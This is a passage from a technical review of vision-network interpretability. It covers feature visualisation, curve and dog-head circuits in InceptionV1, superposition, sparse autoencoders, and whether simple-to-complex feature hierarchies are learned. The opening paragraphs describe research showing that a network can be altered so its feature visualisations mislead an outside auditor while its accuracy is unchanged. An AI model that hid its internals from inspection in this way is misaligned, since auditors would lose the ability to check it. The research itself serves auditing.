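A second method needs no detector, because optimised images usually excite a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to the units of one layer in ResNet-50, whose bias was so negative that it stayed at zero for photographs. The term became active only at the extreme activations that optimisation reaches, where it steered the image towards a chosen pattern. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical pictures, but the network's accuracy didn't change.

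These alterations require control over the network, so they matter most to an outside auditor who has to rely on pictures of someone else's model. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading pictures. But the alterations work because optimised images differ so much from photographs, and this is also true of images optimised for unaltered networks.

### How unaltered networks process the pictures

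If a visualisation of the class "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unaltered InceptionV1. They visualised units in the last layer, because each stands for a known class, and compared the activations that the visualisations and photographs produced in every earlier layer.

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. For each image, it ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest, then measures how well the rankings for two images agree. A correlation is hard to interpret alone, so they placed it on a scale set by photographs:

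normalised similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here v is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s is the average between two photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. For example, if s were 0.50, d were 0.30 and v were 0.32, the score would be (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

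The score was roughly zero in the first two thirds of the layers. There, a visualisation of a cat produced activations no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in low-level details, but they expected it to share mid-level features such as parts of objects.

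Unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the visualisations scored badly. To test whether any unfamiliar image would do so, the researchers recalculated the scale using NINCO, a collection of photographs that contains none of the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same NINCO class still resembled each other much more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs of their class, except in the last few layers.

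The check is narrower than its headline result suggests, because it covered only ten classes, one network and one visualisation method, and didn't include pictures of units in the early or middle layers. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so some of the gap could come from layout. Photographs are often composed in similar ways, such as with the subject near the centre, whereas an optimised image often scatters pieces of an object across the frame. The NINCO comparison can't rule out this explanation because its images are also photographs.

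Passing the check wouldn't prove that a picture is right, either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where cows always stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the unit ignores the cow.

### Why a maximum says little about the rest of a function

Better optimisation can't remove the problem entirely, because activation maximisation finds only the highest point of a function. Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They treat a unit as a function f that maps an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 to an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualisation, which gives the viewer the images with the lowest and highest activations and the values of those activations. The viewer then has to predict f(x) for a new image x.

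A viewer who always guesses that f(x) is halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no other strategy guarantees a smaller error if the viewer knows only that f is a neural network. For any unit and any way of reading its pictures, there is another possible unit with exactly the same pictures for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range at some image. The viewer can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

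A single pixel x is enough to illustrate the proof. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Another rises from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 one equals 0 and the other equals 1. Any prediction for that point is therefore off by at least 0.5 for at least one of them. Both functions are simple enough for a small ReLU network to compute.

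These functions have flat stretches, where many inputs tie for the minimum or maximum. The difficulty remains without ties. Take an image with two pixels, x and y, and compare

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

Both functions have their only minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their only maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so a perfect visualisation would show the same black image and the same white image for both. But at (1, 0), f equals 0.9 and g equals 0.1, so the same photograph would strongly excite one unit and barely affect the other.

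This example goes slightly further than the published proof by Geirhos and colleagues. They conclude that the pictures can't guarantee predictions for affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant) of several inputs, but in the proof they also state that the viewer can recover such a function exactly if its minimum is at (0, 0). The example contradicts that statement, because the shared points only require the two weights to add up to 1.

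The pictures depend on how the image is constrained. If the optimisation fixed the image's length instead of limiting each pixel, the best image for f would be proportional to (0.9, 0.1) and the best image for g to (0.1, 0.9). The pictures would reveal the weights, as they do for a first-layer filter. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation can help in this way when the function is affine, but the function a deep unit computes generally isn't.

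The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. People may read the pictures correctly for the units that training tends to produce, even though other units with the same pictures would mislead them. Nobody knows how common misleading units are in trained networks, and finding out would require a much better theory of what training produces. Geirhos and colleagues found that, among 84 units of InceptionV1, people made better predictions when the direction of steepest ascent changed less during the first steps of optimisation. The correlation was modest (−0.36), and a measure of how straight the whole path was showed no relationship with the accuracy of people's predictions.

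The same argument applies to photographs, since two units could share the five or ten photographs that activate them most and still respond differently to the rest. The advantage of photographs in the human experiments is therefore an empirical finding about particular networks, and no theorem guarantees that a unit's top photographs describe it completely.

### Exploration, photographs and tests

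Geirhos and colleagues still suggest using visualisation to form hypotheses about a unit, but confirming them with other methods and always viewing the pictures alongside photographs from the dataset. Olah and colleagues gave similar advice and had never presented visualisation as sufficient by itself. Adding photographs is sensible given the results of the prediction experiments, although a mixture did no better than either kind of image alone in the occlusion task. A determined adversary can also manipulate which photographs excite a unit most.

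Bladon and Bent are similarly cautious in their work on predicted brain responses. Among the images they produced for the brain's face area from different starting points, the one with the highest predicted activation wasn't the clearest face. They therefore recommend inspecting the whole set, and warn against inferring what a region "really encodes" from such extreme images. Choosing the clearest image is reasonable when looking for a hypothesis, but would bias a test of that hypothesis.

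*Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, by Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), adds a separate test of whether a unit responds to a proposed concept. The method collects photographs that strongly activate the unit, groups the relevant patches and uses CLIP to propose a concept for each group. An image generator then produces pictures of each concept, and the method measures how often they activate the unit. For one unit in ResNet-18, the method proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The generated pictures of beards activated the unit at a rate of 0.26 and those of coats at 0.98, which supported only the second description.

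On a late layer of ResNet-50, concepts from this method activated their units 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of that lead may come from discarding units and concepts that look unreliable. The test can also show that curly coats excite a unit, but it can't show that nothing else does.

Other researchers have tried to improve the pictures themselves by keeping them close to natural images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which rules out high-frequency static. But an image can have the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as a photograph and still not resemble anything real.

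VITAL, the distribution-matching method of Görgün and colleagues, risks copying irrelevant content from photographs. Photographs that activate a beak detector may also contain grass, which would then appear in the optimised image. To reduce this risk, VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit under study. Its images still depend on the photographs the researchers supplied. They should also do better on the similarity check of Geirhos and colleagues almost by design, so a good score would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that never uses photographs.

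Zhou and colleagues change the goal. Instead of looking for the single most exciting image, they ask how a preference for high activation would shift the whole distribution of natural images. If p(x) is the probability of an image and s(x) is the feature's activation, they sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where β sets the strength of the preference. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another).

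Suppose that 90% of images are unrelated to a feature and have activation 0, 10% show fur and have activation 2, and one in a billion is static with activation 10. Activation maximisation returns the static. Sampling with β = 1 instead gives about 45% fur and almost no static. With β = 2, fur rises to about 80% and static to 7%. With β = 3, static makes up more than 99% of the samples. Sampling is therefore a compromise whose result depends on β, and a very large β leads back to maximisation.

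The framework also shows a weakness in choosing photographs above a fixed activation threshold. Strong activations are rare, so many of the chosen photographs lie just above the threshold, and a small shift in the threshold can change much of the set.

In practice, the diffusion model stands in for p(x), so the samples reflect that model's approximation of natural images. The raters found these pictures clearer than MACO's and described them more consistently, but they weren't predicting how the feature would respond to new photographs. It remains unknown whether these pictures would close the gap Borowski and colleagues found.

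### What remains of the claim about order

The broad progression from simple to complex features doesn't depend on optimised images, because it also appears in the first-layer weights and in the photographs that Zeiler and Fergus collected for randomly chosen later channels. Such photographs were also informative in the prediction experiments. Borowski and colleagues found fairly high accuracy across most layers of InceptionV1, so people could match both the stripes and colours of lower layers and the object parts of higher ones.

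The results of Geirhos and colleagues cast less doubt on the progression from simple to complex features than on the interpretation of individual pictures. They checked pictures of whole classes, while the evidence for the progression comes from pictures of units in each layer. Their altered networks show that the pictures could be wrong, but because the pictures agree with photographs, the overall trend in ordinary networks is unlikely to be an artefact of optimisation.

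There is less support for the stronger claim that later units come closer to human concepts. Features can become more complex without becoming easier for people to understand. In the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, a layer's depth made little difference to how well people could predict its units' responses in most of the networks. The clear exceptions were two networks trained on the much larger collection of captioned images, where later layers were easier to interpret.

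Labels such as "dog snout detector" are also less certain than the progression itself. They describe what excites a unit most, and people's predictions became much worse when the photographs were even slightly less extreme. The progression can therefore still be claimed for each unit's strongest responses, but the experiments don't show whether it holds for weaker ones, which include the responses to 99 out of every 100 photographs.

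## Are complex features built from the simpler ones before them?

Pictures of separate layers leave out the weights between units, so they can't show whether complex features are built from simpler ones. A dog's-head unit with large weights from eye and snout units could have the same picture as one that adds up weak signals from a hundred units that nobody can interpret.

### Reading the weights

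The weights distinguish the two cases, because each input contributes its activation multiplied by its weight. An eye unit with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the head unit's total, while a wheel unit with activation 3 and a weight of −1 subtracts 3. In a convolutional layer, each pair of channels has one weight per position in the filter, so a 5×5 filter has 25. Researchers can display these weights as a small map of where the earlier feature excites the later unit and where it inhibits it.

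In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. Once they had identified the features at both ends of a connection in InceptionV1, they often found regular and even symmetrical patterns in the weights, though they had expected the circuits to be a mess.

The published maps are approximations. Many filters in InceptionV1 work in two steps. A 1×1 filter condenses the channels into a smaller number, and a 3×3 or 5×5 filter takes these as its input. The maps multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between the steps. Suppose an early unit has weights of 2 and −1 to two intermediate channels, and these have weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to a later unit. The map shows 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. But if the early unit is active alone, the ReLU keeps the second channel at zero, and the true effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

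### The first five layers

The circuits researchers first surveyed all 1,056 units in the network's first five layers. They sorted the units into families, such as detectors for the same shape at different orientations, and used the weights to work out how each family is built from the previous layer. The first layer, conv2d0, contains mostly edge and colour-contrast filters.

| Layer | Some of its features | Main inputs from earlier features |
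|---|---|---|
| conv2d1 | Edges, whichever side is dark | Edge filters at similar orientations, including pairs with dark and light swapped |
| conv2d2 | Lines, corners, tiny curves | Short edge segments in a suitable arrangement |
| mixed3a | Small circles | Tiny curves and a cruder circle detector |
| mixed3a | Triangles | Lines |
| mixed3a | Absence of colour | Colour detectors, with negative weights |
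| mixed3b | Boundaries of objects | Several cues, including a change from fine to coarse detail |

Some of these circuits resemble simple logic. The detector for black-and-white regions has almost no large positive weights. In simplified form, it computes

max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂ − …)

where each c is the activation of a colour detector. The result is 1 if all the colour detectors are silent and 0 if any of them reaches 1. The edge detectors in conv2d1 do the opposite: they respond if any one of several inputs is active. This makes them less sensitive to the exact position of an edge.

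The survey supports composition in the early layers, but the researchers gave many units only a few minutes' attention and called their families of units ad hoc. In mixed3b they found many units with no simple description, including some that seemed partway towards detecting animal body parts but still responded to much else. To let readers check for cherry-picking, they published each unit's weights to the 50 units most strongly connected to it in each neighbouring layer.

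### Curve detectors

Curve detectors have received much closer study. Most researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain true detectors for ears or cars, and curve detectors are an intermediate case. Curves are also easy to draw, which makes controlled experiments possible. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten units in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation.

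Optimised images for these units always showed curves, even when a term was added to make the images more diverse. But such images show only what activates a unit most strongly. To cover the rest of the range for unit 379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all the photographs that strongly activated the unit contained curves at the right orientation.

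However, the unit was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the photographs that weakly activated it had no obvious curve. The researchers therefore weighted each response by its size, so that one activation of 9 counted as much as nine activations of 1. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to noise and labelling errors. Faint curves were hard to spot after hours of looking at curves, and images of what had driven the unit showed some that the labels had missed. But the researchers made those images by optimising for the unit's own inputs, many of which are curve and line detectors, so the images aren't an independent check.

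Drawn curves gave clearer results. Some raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. When they rotated a photograph, one unit's response faded as the next unit's rose. But barely visible changes to a curve could shift a response by several standard deviations, and the ten units left two large gaps in the range of orientations they covered.

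The weights explain much of this behaviour. The units in mixed3b take their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. When an earlier and a later curve detector have the same orientation, the positive weights between them lie along a curve, and the surrounding weights are negative or close to zero. The later unit therefore responds when the earlier one detects pieces of curve at successive points along a longer curve. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same path. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve that the later unit detects.

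Curve detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves facing the wrong way, but negative weights remove this response in mixed3b. Suppose each mixed3a detector has activation 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one. A later unit that takes one detector's activation and subtracts that of the oppositely oriented detector gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the right curve and max(0, 0.3 − 1) = 0 for the wrong one.

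It is easy to invent a plausible explanation for a few large weights, so *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) also tested whether its explanation was enough to produce the behaviour. The researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, using the method they had inferred from InceptionV1. The hand-set units responded to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

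The hand-built network is the best evidence for composition in this work, because it shows that combining lines and simpler curves in the proposed way is enough to detect curves. InceptionV1 may also rely on something else, since its trained units have many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain.

### Dog heads

The usual account of the hierarchy depends more on objects than on curves. The main example in *Zoom In* is a circuit for dogs' heads, which spans four layers and combines features such as eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

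A unit could detect a dog's head by responding to a jumble of these parts in any arrangement. InceptionV1 has a more elaborate method. Over three layers, separate groups of units respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Later units then respond to both. A simplified version, where l and r are the evidence for each direction, is

L = max(0, l − r)

R = max(0, r − l)

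D = L + R

A head facing left gives l = 1 and r = 0, so D = 1. A head facing right also gives D = 1. A jumble with equal evidence for both directions gives D = 0.

The maps of weights also show that position matters. For example, units for a head with a neck receive positive input from a head only on the side where the head should be. This is direct evidence, at least in this circuit, against the idea that the network just adds up patches of dog-like texture. But Olah and colleagues note that parts of the head also influence the later detectors by routes that bypass the left and right groups, and they don't report how much each route contributes. They planned to test their account by editing the weights, but none of the later articles in the series was about dog heads.

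### Cars and superposition

A unit in the layer mixed4c detects cars. It has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its filter and from wheel detectors in the lower part, as the textbook account predicts. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, where one might have expected a better car detector.

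These units are polysemantic, like the unit in mixed4e that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing each feature with its own combination of units.

Suppose that a layer has only two units, u₁ and u₂. A poodle activates u₁, a terrier activates u₂, and a car activates both. The next layer can recover all three features:

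poodle = max(0, u₁ − u₂)

terrier = max(0, u₂ − u₁)

car = max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1)

A poodle alone gives (u₁, u₂) = (1, 0), so only the poodle formula equals 1. A car gives (1, 1), so only the car formula equals 1. The scheme fails if a poodle and a terrier appear together, because they also give (1, 1). Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Larger layers have much more room for it, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions n, while at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular.

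*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if a layer has more features than units, some units must be polysemantic. But polysemantic units don't prove that features outnumber units. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), they can also arise by accident, or because a layer's features lie at an angle to its units, even when there is room for every feature. The car circuit is more suggestive than an isolated polysemantic unit because mixed4c already had a clean car detector, which the next layer mixed with other features.

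Complex features could still be built from simpler ones under superposition, but this is much harder to verify. If a unit that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible links between features. The weight alone doesn't show whether the earlier unit's car feature contributes to the later unit's response to dogs or to something else. Superposition also means that a unit with no clear description may still carry part of a recognisable feature.

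### Features missing among the units

Sparse autoencoders offer a way round this problem. They approximate a layer's list of activations, x, as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is its strength for the current image, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero by penalising their total. In the example with two units, the activations (1, 1) could mean a car, or a poodle and a terrier together. With every direction scaled to length 1, the total strength is √2, about 1.4, for the car and 2 for the two dogs. The autoencoder therefore represents the activations as a car because of the penalty, not because of anything in the image. This is usually right if dogs of different breeds seldom appear together.

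Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the five layers that the survey had covered. Gorton tested the resulting directions in mixed3b with the same kind of drawn curves that the earlier researchers had used. Some closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations that no single unit covered. The layer therefore seems to represent the orientations that were missing from the list of units.

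Other directions separated the meanings of polysemantic units. The autoencoder split unit 44 in conv2d1, which the survey could not classify, into brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. A "double curve" unit in mixed3b, which responded to two very different orientations, split mainly into two single curves and a remaining double curve. Gorton suspected that the remaining double curve was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. The response of that double curve shrank while those of the single curves grew.

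Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested the trend systematically. InceptionV1 divides its later layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and many features were spread across several branches. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), gives examples of features spread over more than one layer. This is a limitation of the earlier work, because a circuit that lists only single units could miss much of a feature spread out in either way.

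Finding more interpretable features within a layer also does not show how the next layer uses them. Interpretable features may not even be a product of training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for autoencoder features fail to separate trained models from ones with random weights. The evidence for the new curve detectors is stronger than such scores, because Gorton measured their responses to controlled images and they complete a family that researchers already knew.

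### How much of the network has an explanation?

The survey covered roughly a tenth of InceptionV1's units, all in the layers closest to the image, and the detailed study of curves covered ten units. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They argue that the basic function of most families is clear at a glance, but a glance relies on feature visualisations and the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, and these predict the unit's ordinary behaviour poorly.

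For the later circuits, Olah and colleagues chose a few examples they considered illustrative, so the dog and car circuits show that such structures exist but not how common they are. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes this kind of manual analysis as impractical for large models.

Evidence about other networks is mixed. Curve detectors also appear in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but Olah and colleagues called their evidence for shared features anecdotal. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) systematically compared pairs of independently trained vision models with up to 5 billion weights. They ran the same images through both models and looked for units that were each other's closest match. The number of matched units grew with the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6,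 a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls by about 60%.

The matched units also became more selective in larger models, while the unmatched units, which made up a growing share, still responded to a mix of features. Explaining units one at a time would therefore cover a smaller share of a larger model. Dravid and colleagues matched units by their activations, so their results don't show that different models compute the shared features in the same way.

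Most of the circuit claims about InceptionV1 rest on observation of its units and weights. Intervention is a stricter test, and the hand-built curve detectors come close to it. *Zoom In* reports no intervention for the dog and car circuits.

Interventions have since become routine. Andrade (2025) pruned an image network to find the connections needed for each category, then tested the remaining circuits on new images. They kept 90.9% of the full network's accuracy at an average sparsity of 45.3%. Each category therefore depends on only about half of the network, but that is still far more than the handful of units in a typical circuit diagram. Pruning also doesn't show whether the remaining connections join features that people can name.

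*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) comes closer to testing composition. It removes a proposed circuit by fixing the circuit's features at their median values, then measures how much the model's behaviour changes. It also tests whether the connections are causal. Circuits made of autoencoder features were more compact than circuits made of single units, as superposition would predict.

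Even a careful intervention can make a circuit look simpler than it is. *FlyHack* (2026) examines models of a fly's motion vision, each with 604 connections. The researchers ranked the connections by the effect of removing each one alone, then kept only those with the largest effects. They needed a median of 320 connections to reproduce the full model's behaviour on at least six of eight test clips. When they replaced the other connections' signals with averages for the same clip instead of zeros, sets with a median of 4.5 connections often seemed sufficient. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the eye to the output, so the averages must have carried information about the correct output. Fly models aren't image classifiers, but the result is a reason for caution about any circuit diagram that shows only the largest weights.

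### Do circuits show that training finds programs?

In a January 2026 essay, Zach Furman used the InceptionV1 circuits to support a broader claim, that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which operates on only a few inputs. Every layered network is trivially made of such pieces, so the claim is that training arranges them into a method suited to the task. In InceptionV1, the same edge detectors help to detect wheels, faces and buildings, much as a program reuses its subroutines.

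Furman's other main example is a small network trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later in training, it began to answer new questions correctly, and researchers found a trigonometric method for addition in its weights. The training data contained only questions and answers, not this method, just as ImageNet contains labelled images but no instructions for detecting edges or wheels.

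Furman concedes that such clean and complete results are very rare and the known cases could be exceptions, but suggests that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. If neuroscientists studied a games console by disabling its transistors one at a time, they would find a mess, even though the machine runs a program. Polysemantic units might be a similar illusion. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks messy units refute the hypothesis. But if clean circuits count in its favour and messy ones don't count against it, circuits can illustrate the hypothesis but are a weak test of it.

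Several readers objected. One, who had a doctorate in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), couldn't see what the essay added to the familiar idea that networks fit functions made of parts. Another pointed out that any trained network is already a program and that all networks with the same architecture are equally long, so the hypothesis should be about simple functions. Furman answered that two networks can compute the same function by different methods, and that training can only make small changes to a network's current method. The same reader noted that the choice of architecture and training data also affects how well networks perform on new examples, which a general preference for simplicity doesn't explain.

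The objection most relevant to hierarchical learning came from a reader who recalled an experiment that combined several easy image problems into one task. The correct output depended on whether an odd or even number of the problems had the answer "yes". Training stopped working at about four problems when this output was the only label, but worked for up to 20 when the separate problems were labelled too. Every version of the task had a compact solution built from simple parts, but training often failed to find it unless the labels revealed the parts. Furman agreed that gradient descent can miss short programs, and gave the example of cryptographic functions, which are quick to compute but whose outputs look random to any efficient learner.

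## Does the order from simple to complex come from learning or from the architecture?

Part of the order from simple to complex is built into the architecture of a convolutional network, because units in early layers receive input from only a small area of the image. With 3×3 filters, a third-layer unit receives input from an area only 7 pixels wide, so no amount of training could make it detect a face 60 pixels wide.

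Pooling makes receptive fields grow faster. Eight 3×3 convolutional layers alone give a receptive field 17 pixels wide. If 2×2 pooling halves the resolution after the second, fourth and sixth layers, the width increases to 68 pixels. This fits the jump in complexity that Olah and colleagues saw in GoogLeNet just after a pooling step.

But a unit's receptive field sets only an upper limit on the size of the pattern it can detect. A filter with 1 at its centre and 0 everywhere else copies its input, so a unit on top of eight such layers could have a receptive field 17 pixels wide and still respond to a single pixel. The architecture doesn't determine whether a late unit detects an edge, a patch of fur or a whole dog. It also doesn't explain why first-layer units detect edges rather than other small patterns.

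### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has the same receptive fields as a trained one, so it shows what the architecture provides without training. Theodosis's *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* describes an untrained unit as a random mixture of possible detectors. A mixture of a vertical and a horizontal edge detector is hardly an edge detector. During training, the units specialise in one or the other.

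The training task seems to have little effect on first-layer features. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) point out in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that edge filters and colour blobs appear with many image collections and training objectives, including some that use no labels. These features are so common that researchers suspect a software bug when a network lacks them.

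The same study tested how useful random features are by giving the first few layers of an eight-layer ImageNet network random weights, freezing them, and training the rest. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. Earlier work on smaller networks had found random filters almost as good as learned ones. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the learned filters in that work may have overfitted a small dataset. They also note that their own network with three random layers failed to converge, so different settings might have given better results.

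This control measures how useful the features are, not how complex the units' preferred patterns are. Deeper units with random weights also tend to prefer larger patterns, because their weights draw on the whole receptive field, which grows with depth. Pictures in which the patterns only get larger would therefore be weak evidence of learning. Recognisable content is better evidence, since nothing about random weights would make a unit prefer a dog's face to any other pattern of the same size.

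### The same architecture with different training

Another way to separate the two explanations is to keep the architecture fixed and change the training. Yosinski and colleagues did this in their main experiment, to measure how well features transfer between tasks. They split the 1,000 ImageNet categories at random into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. If the resulting network matched the 62.5% top-1 accuracy of the network trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for both tasks.

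Accuracy could also be lower because the new upper layers did not work well with the frozen lower ones. As a control, the researchers copied network B's own lower layers and retrained the upper layers on B.

The first two layers transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer 3 and more from layer 4 onwards. In the middle of the network, most of the drop also appeared in the control, so those features weren't necessarily specific to A. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during joint training, and retraining only the upper layers couldn't restore this fit. At layers 6 and 7 the control's accuracy fell only a little, so most of the drop came from features specific to A.

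The loss was larger when the tasks were less alike. By the last copied layer, it reached 8% with the random split and 25% when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

These networks are outdated, but the experiment is still relevant to the question. Networks A and B had identical receptive fields, so the differences between their late layers came from training. However, the result is about how general the features are, and a general feature isn't necessarily simple.

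In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison by visualising randomly chosen units in five models that shared one architecture but were trained differently. Early layers mostly showed low-level patterns in all five. In late layers, CLIP's units responded to recognisable things, those of the vision model DINOv2 to complex abstract shapes, and those of the other three models to particular textures. Training therefore affects whether late units seem to detect objects at all, as well as which objects they detect.

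### Whole objects or small patches?

A network may be able to classify photographs without the whole-object detectors that come last in the usual account of the hierarchy. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this by keeping a network deep while limiting its receptive field. They started from ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which cover a single position and so don't enlarge the receptive field. In the resulting networks, called BagNets, each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version, in images 224 pixels wide.

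A BagNet scores each patch for each class and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are. Five loose wheels would therefore count as stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. Yet BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, with 17-pixel patches. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

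ImageNet can therefore be classified fairly well without whole-object detectors, but ordinary networks might still use them. To test this, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs, roughly preserving local patterns but destroying their arrangement. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked separate parts of an image, one at a time and then together. If the parts contribute independently, the separate effects should add up to the joint effect. This was roughly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks.

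In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked people and networks to classify images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

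The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so it can't have caused the original preference for texture by itself. Classifying the repainted images also took more than small patches. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version.

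Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation. In the mixed images, the texture often covered the background as well as the object, and it included colours and fragments of outline. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time instead. They cut images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, or used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

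| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this dependence. But the comparison between shape and texture is uneven because, by their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles. Comparing viewers within a column is safer, and there the ResNet-50 with basic training does much worse than people when local shape is disrupted.

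The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues define texture broadly enough to include an image filled with bottles, which contains a lot of local shape. In the later study, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy with tiles about 75 pixels wide but lost most of it with tiles about 37 pixels wide. This suggests the network relies on structures larger than a patch of fur but smaller than a whole animal, which would fit parts better than objects.

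All these tests measure what a network's classification depends on, so they could miss a whole-dog detector in a late layer if it had little influence on the answer. Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that deeper layers contain shape information that classification doesn't consistently use.

### When every layer can see the whole image

Vision transformers provide a test without the receptive-field limit. A typical one cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. An operation called attention then lets every patch collect information from all the others. In simplified form, patch i's representation zᵢ becomes

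zᵢ + aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + …

where vⱼ is information from patch j. The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and depend on the contents of the patches. Each layer has several "heads", which do this in parallel with different weights. A first-layer head can therefore combine opposite corners of the image.

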